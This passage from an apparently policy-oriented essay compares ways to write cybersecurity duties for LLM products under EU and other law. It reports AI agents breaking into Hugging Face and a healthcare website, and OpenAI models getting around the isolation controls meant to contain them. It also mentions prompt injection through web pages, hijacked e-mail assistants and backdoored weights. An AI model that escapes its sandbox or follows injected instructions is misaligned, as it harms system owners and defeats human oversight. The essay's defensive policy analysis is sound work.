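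Ludvigsen's argument about unpredictability is strong for an LLM that decides on its own whether to admit someone to a network, but other parts of the case are weaker. A model that nobody fully understands does not necessarily depend on secrecy, since its weights can be public and still hard to interpret. The evidence on coding comes from 2022 and 2023 studies of GitHub's Copilot, which are a poor guide to current models. Ludvigsen also treats Article 15's requirement of "appropriate" cybersecurity as weaker than the Cyber Resilience Act's standard, but that law too requires an "appropriate" level based on the risks.

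More importantly, these laws apply to products and organisations, not to a model on its own. A product can be secure even if its model is unreliable, provided ordinary software decides what the model may do, and Ludvigsen's first remedy allows for this. A duty that no LLM product could meet would not close the gaps, because regulators would have to either ban most of the market or ignore the breach, and vendors would not learn which measures to take.

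### The case for established security practice

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, thinks companies already know much of what they should do. McKinney and Python (2026) argue in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that long-established precautions could have prevented the recent break-ins by AI agents, including those at Hugging Face and an Australian healthcare website. They blame a failure to take basic precautions when testing AI on internet-connected systems, and poor monitoring that left most incidents undetected until long afterwards.

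Two months earlier, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, said that stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have mitigated or prevented the Hugging Face incident. They want any new law to close gaps in existing law and stop AI companies from taking unreasonable risks with the public's security.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* partly supports this. It reports that the company's models were running with reduced safeguards and got around controls meant to isolate them. So OpenAI followed the established practice of isolating a risky system, but the isolation was too weak to hold these agents. A duty to use a sandbox would have made little difference unless it also specified how strong the sandbox had to be, and established practice doesn't set that standard for an attacker that can search for a way out by itself.

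Established practice is a good guide to both test cases. Keeping customers' data apart is an old rule of shared computing, and a shared cache breaks it. Computer scientists have recommended since the 1970s that a program have only the access it needs, which would limit what a hijacked e-mail assistant could send. Established practice helps much less against a backdoor in a model's weights, a sentence that distorts a CV ranking or a false count of hidden tokens.

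*A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) cautions that "cybersecurity" can substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. One such choice is how much speed an assistant should give up to handle e-mails more safely. Engineers cannot settle that from past practice alone.

### Five ways to draft a security rule

Lawmakers can use broad duties, detailed lists, or both. The table compares five methods by the gaps they affect. None of them closes the reach gap, which depends on who the rule applies to.

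| Method | Gaps it narrows | Gaps it widens | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open duty | Naming, timing | Verification | GDPR Article 32, US consumer protection |
| Closed list | Verification | Naming, timing | UK rules for connected consumer products |
| List an agency can update | Naming, timing | Verification, until a test exists | CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities |
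| Standard revised on a fixed cycle | Verification | Timing | Payment card security standard |
| Duty to limit damage | Naming, part of verification | Requirement, for harm that nobody can contain | NIS2; Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 |

A general security duty applies to a new attack as soon as someone invents it. It can also cover many parties. OpenAI proposes that governments require developers, companies that run models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control, which would include whoever manages a shared cache. Regulators can clarify a general duty without changing the law. For example, New York's financial regulator issued guidance that companies should consider AI risks under its existing cybersecurity rules, according to Covington's *Eight key considerations for lawyers addressing cyber risks* (2026). Without such guidance, a company may learn what the duty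 required only after a breach.

Since April 2024, the UK has applied a closed list of three requirements to makers of connected consumer products. They may not use universal default passwords, must publish a contact for security reports and must say how long they will provide updates. Inspectors can check these requirements quickly, but a smart speaker with an LLM could meet all three and still follow instructions hidden in a web page it reads aloud.

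A list that an agency can update avoids part of this problem. In 2021, CISA began to publish a list of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit and gave US federal agencies a deadline to fix each one. CISA could add an entry within days. This worked because most entries had a patch, so agencies could check whether they had installed it. An entry for prompt injection would have no patch, so CISA would have to write a test or prescribe a defence.

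When a standard is revised on a fixed cycle, companies know when its requirements will change. The council that sets security rules for payment cards adopted a three-year cycle in 2010 and published version 3.0 of its standard in November 2013. It had to issue version 3.1 early, in April 2015, because researchers had found serious flaws in SSL, an encryption protocol that the standard accepted. An AI security standard with a fixed cycle would also need a way to make urgent changes, since it could otherwise leave a new attack on agents unaddressed for years.

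A duty to limit damage does not require anyone to predict the attack. NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to prevent incidents or minimise their impact, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require products to reduce the impact of an incident. For the e-mail assistant, such a duty could mean that a person must approve any message that sends files outside the company, and an inspector can check that this approval is required. The duty does not help with the cache leak, because the damage cannot be contained once another customer has learned a prompt's contents. It also does little about a distorted CV ranking.

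The best approach is probably to combine a general duty to limit damage with a list of defences against attacks whose harm cannot be contained afterwards. An agency should be able to update the list. Separate caches would be a good first entry, because they already exist and an inspector can verify them. The AI Act already lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but gives it no such power over the attacks in Article 15(5). Naming shared caches or prompt injection there would therefore take another amendment by Parliament and the Council.
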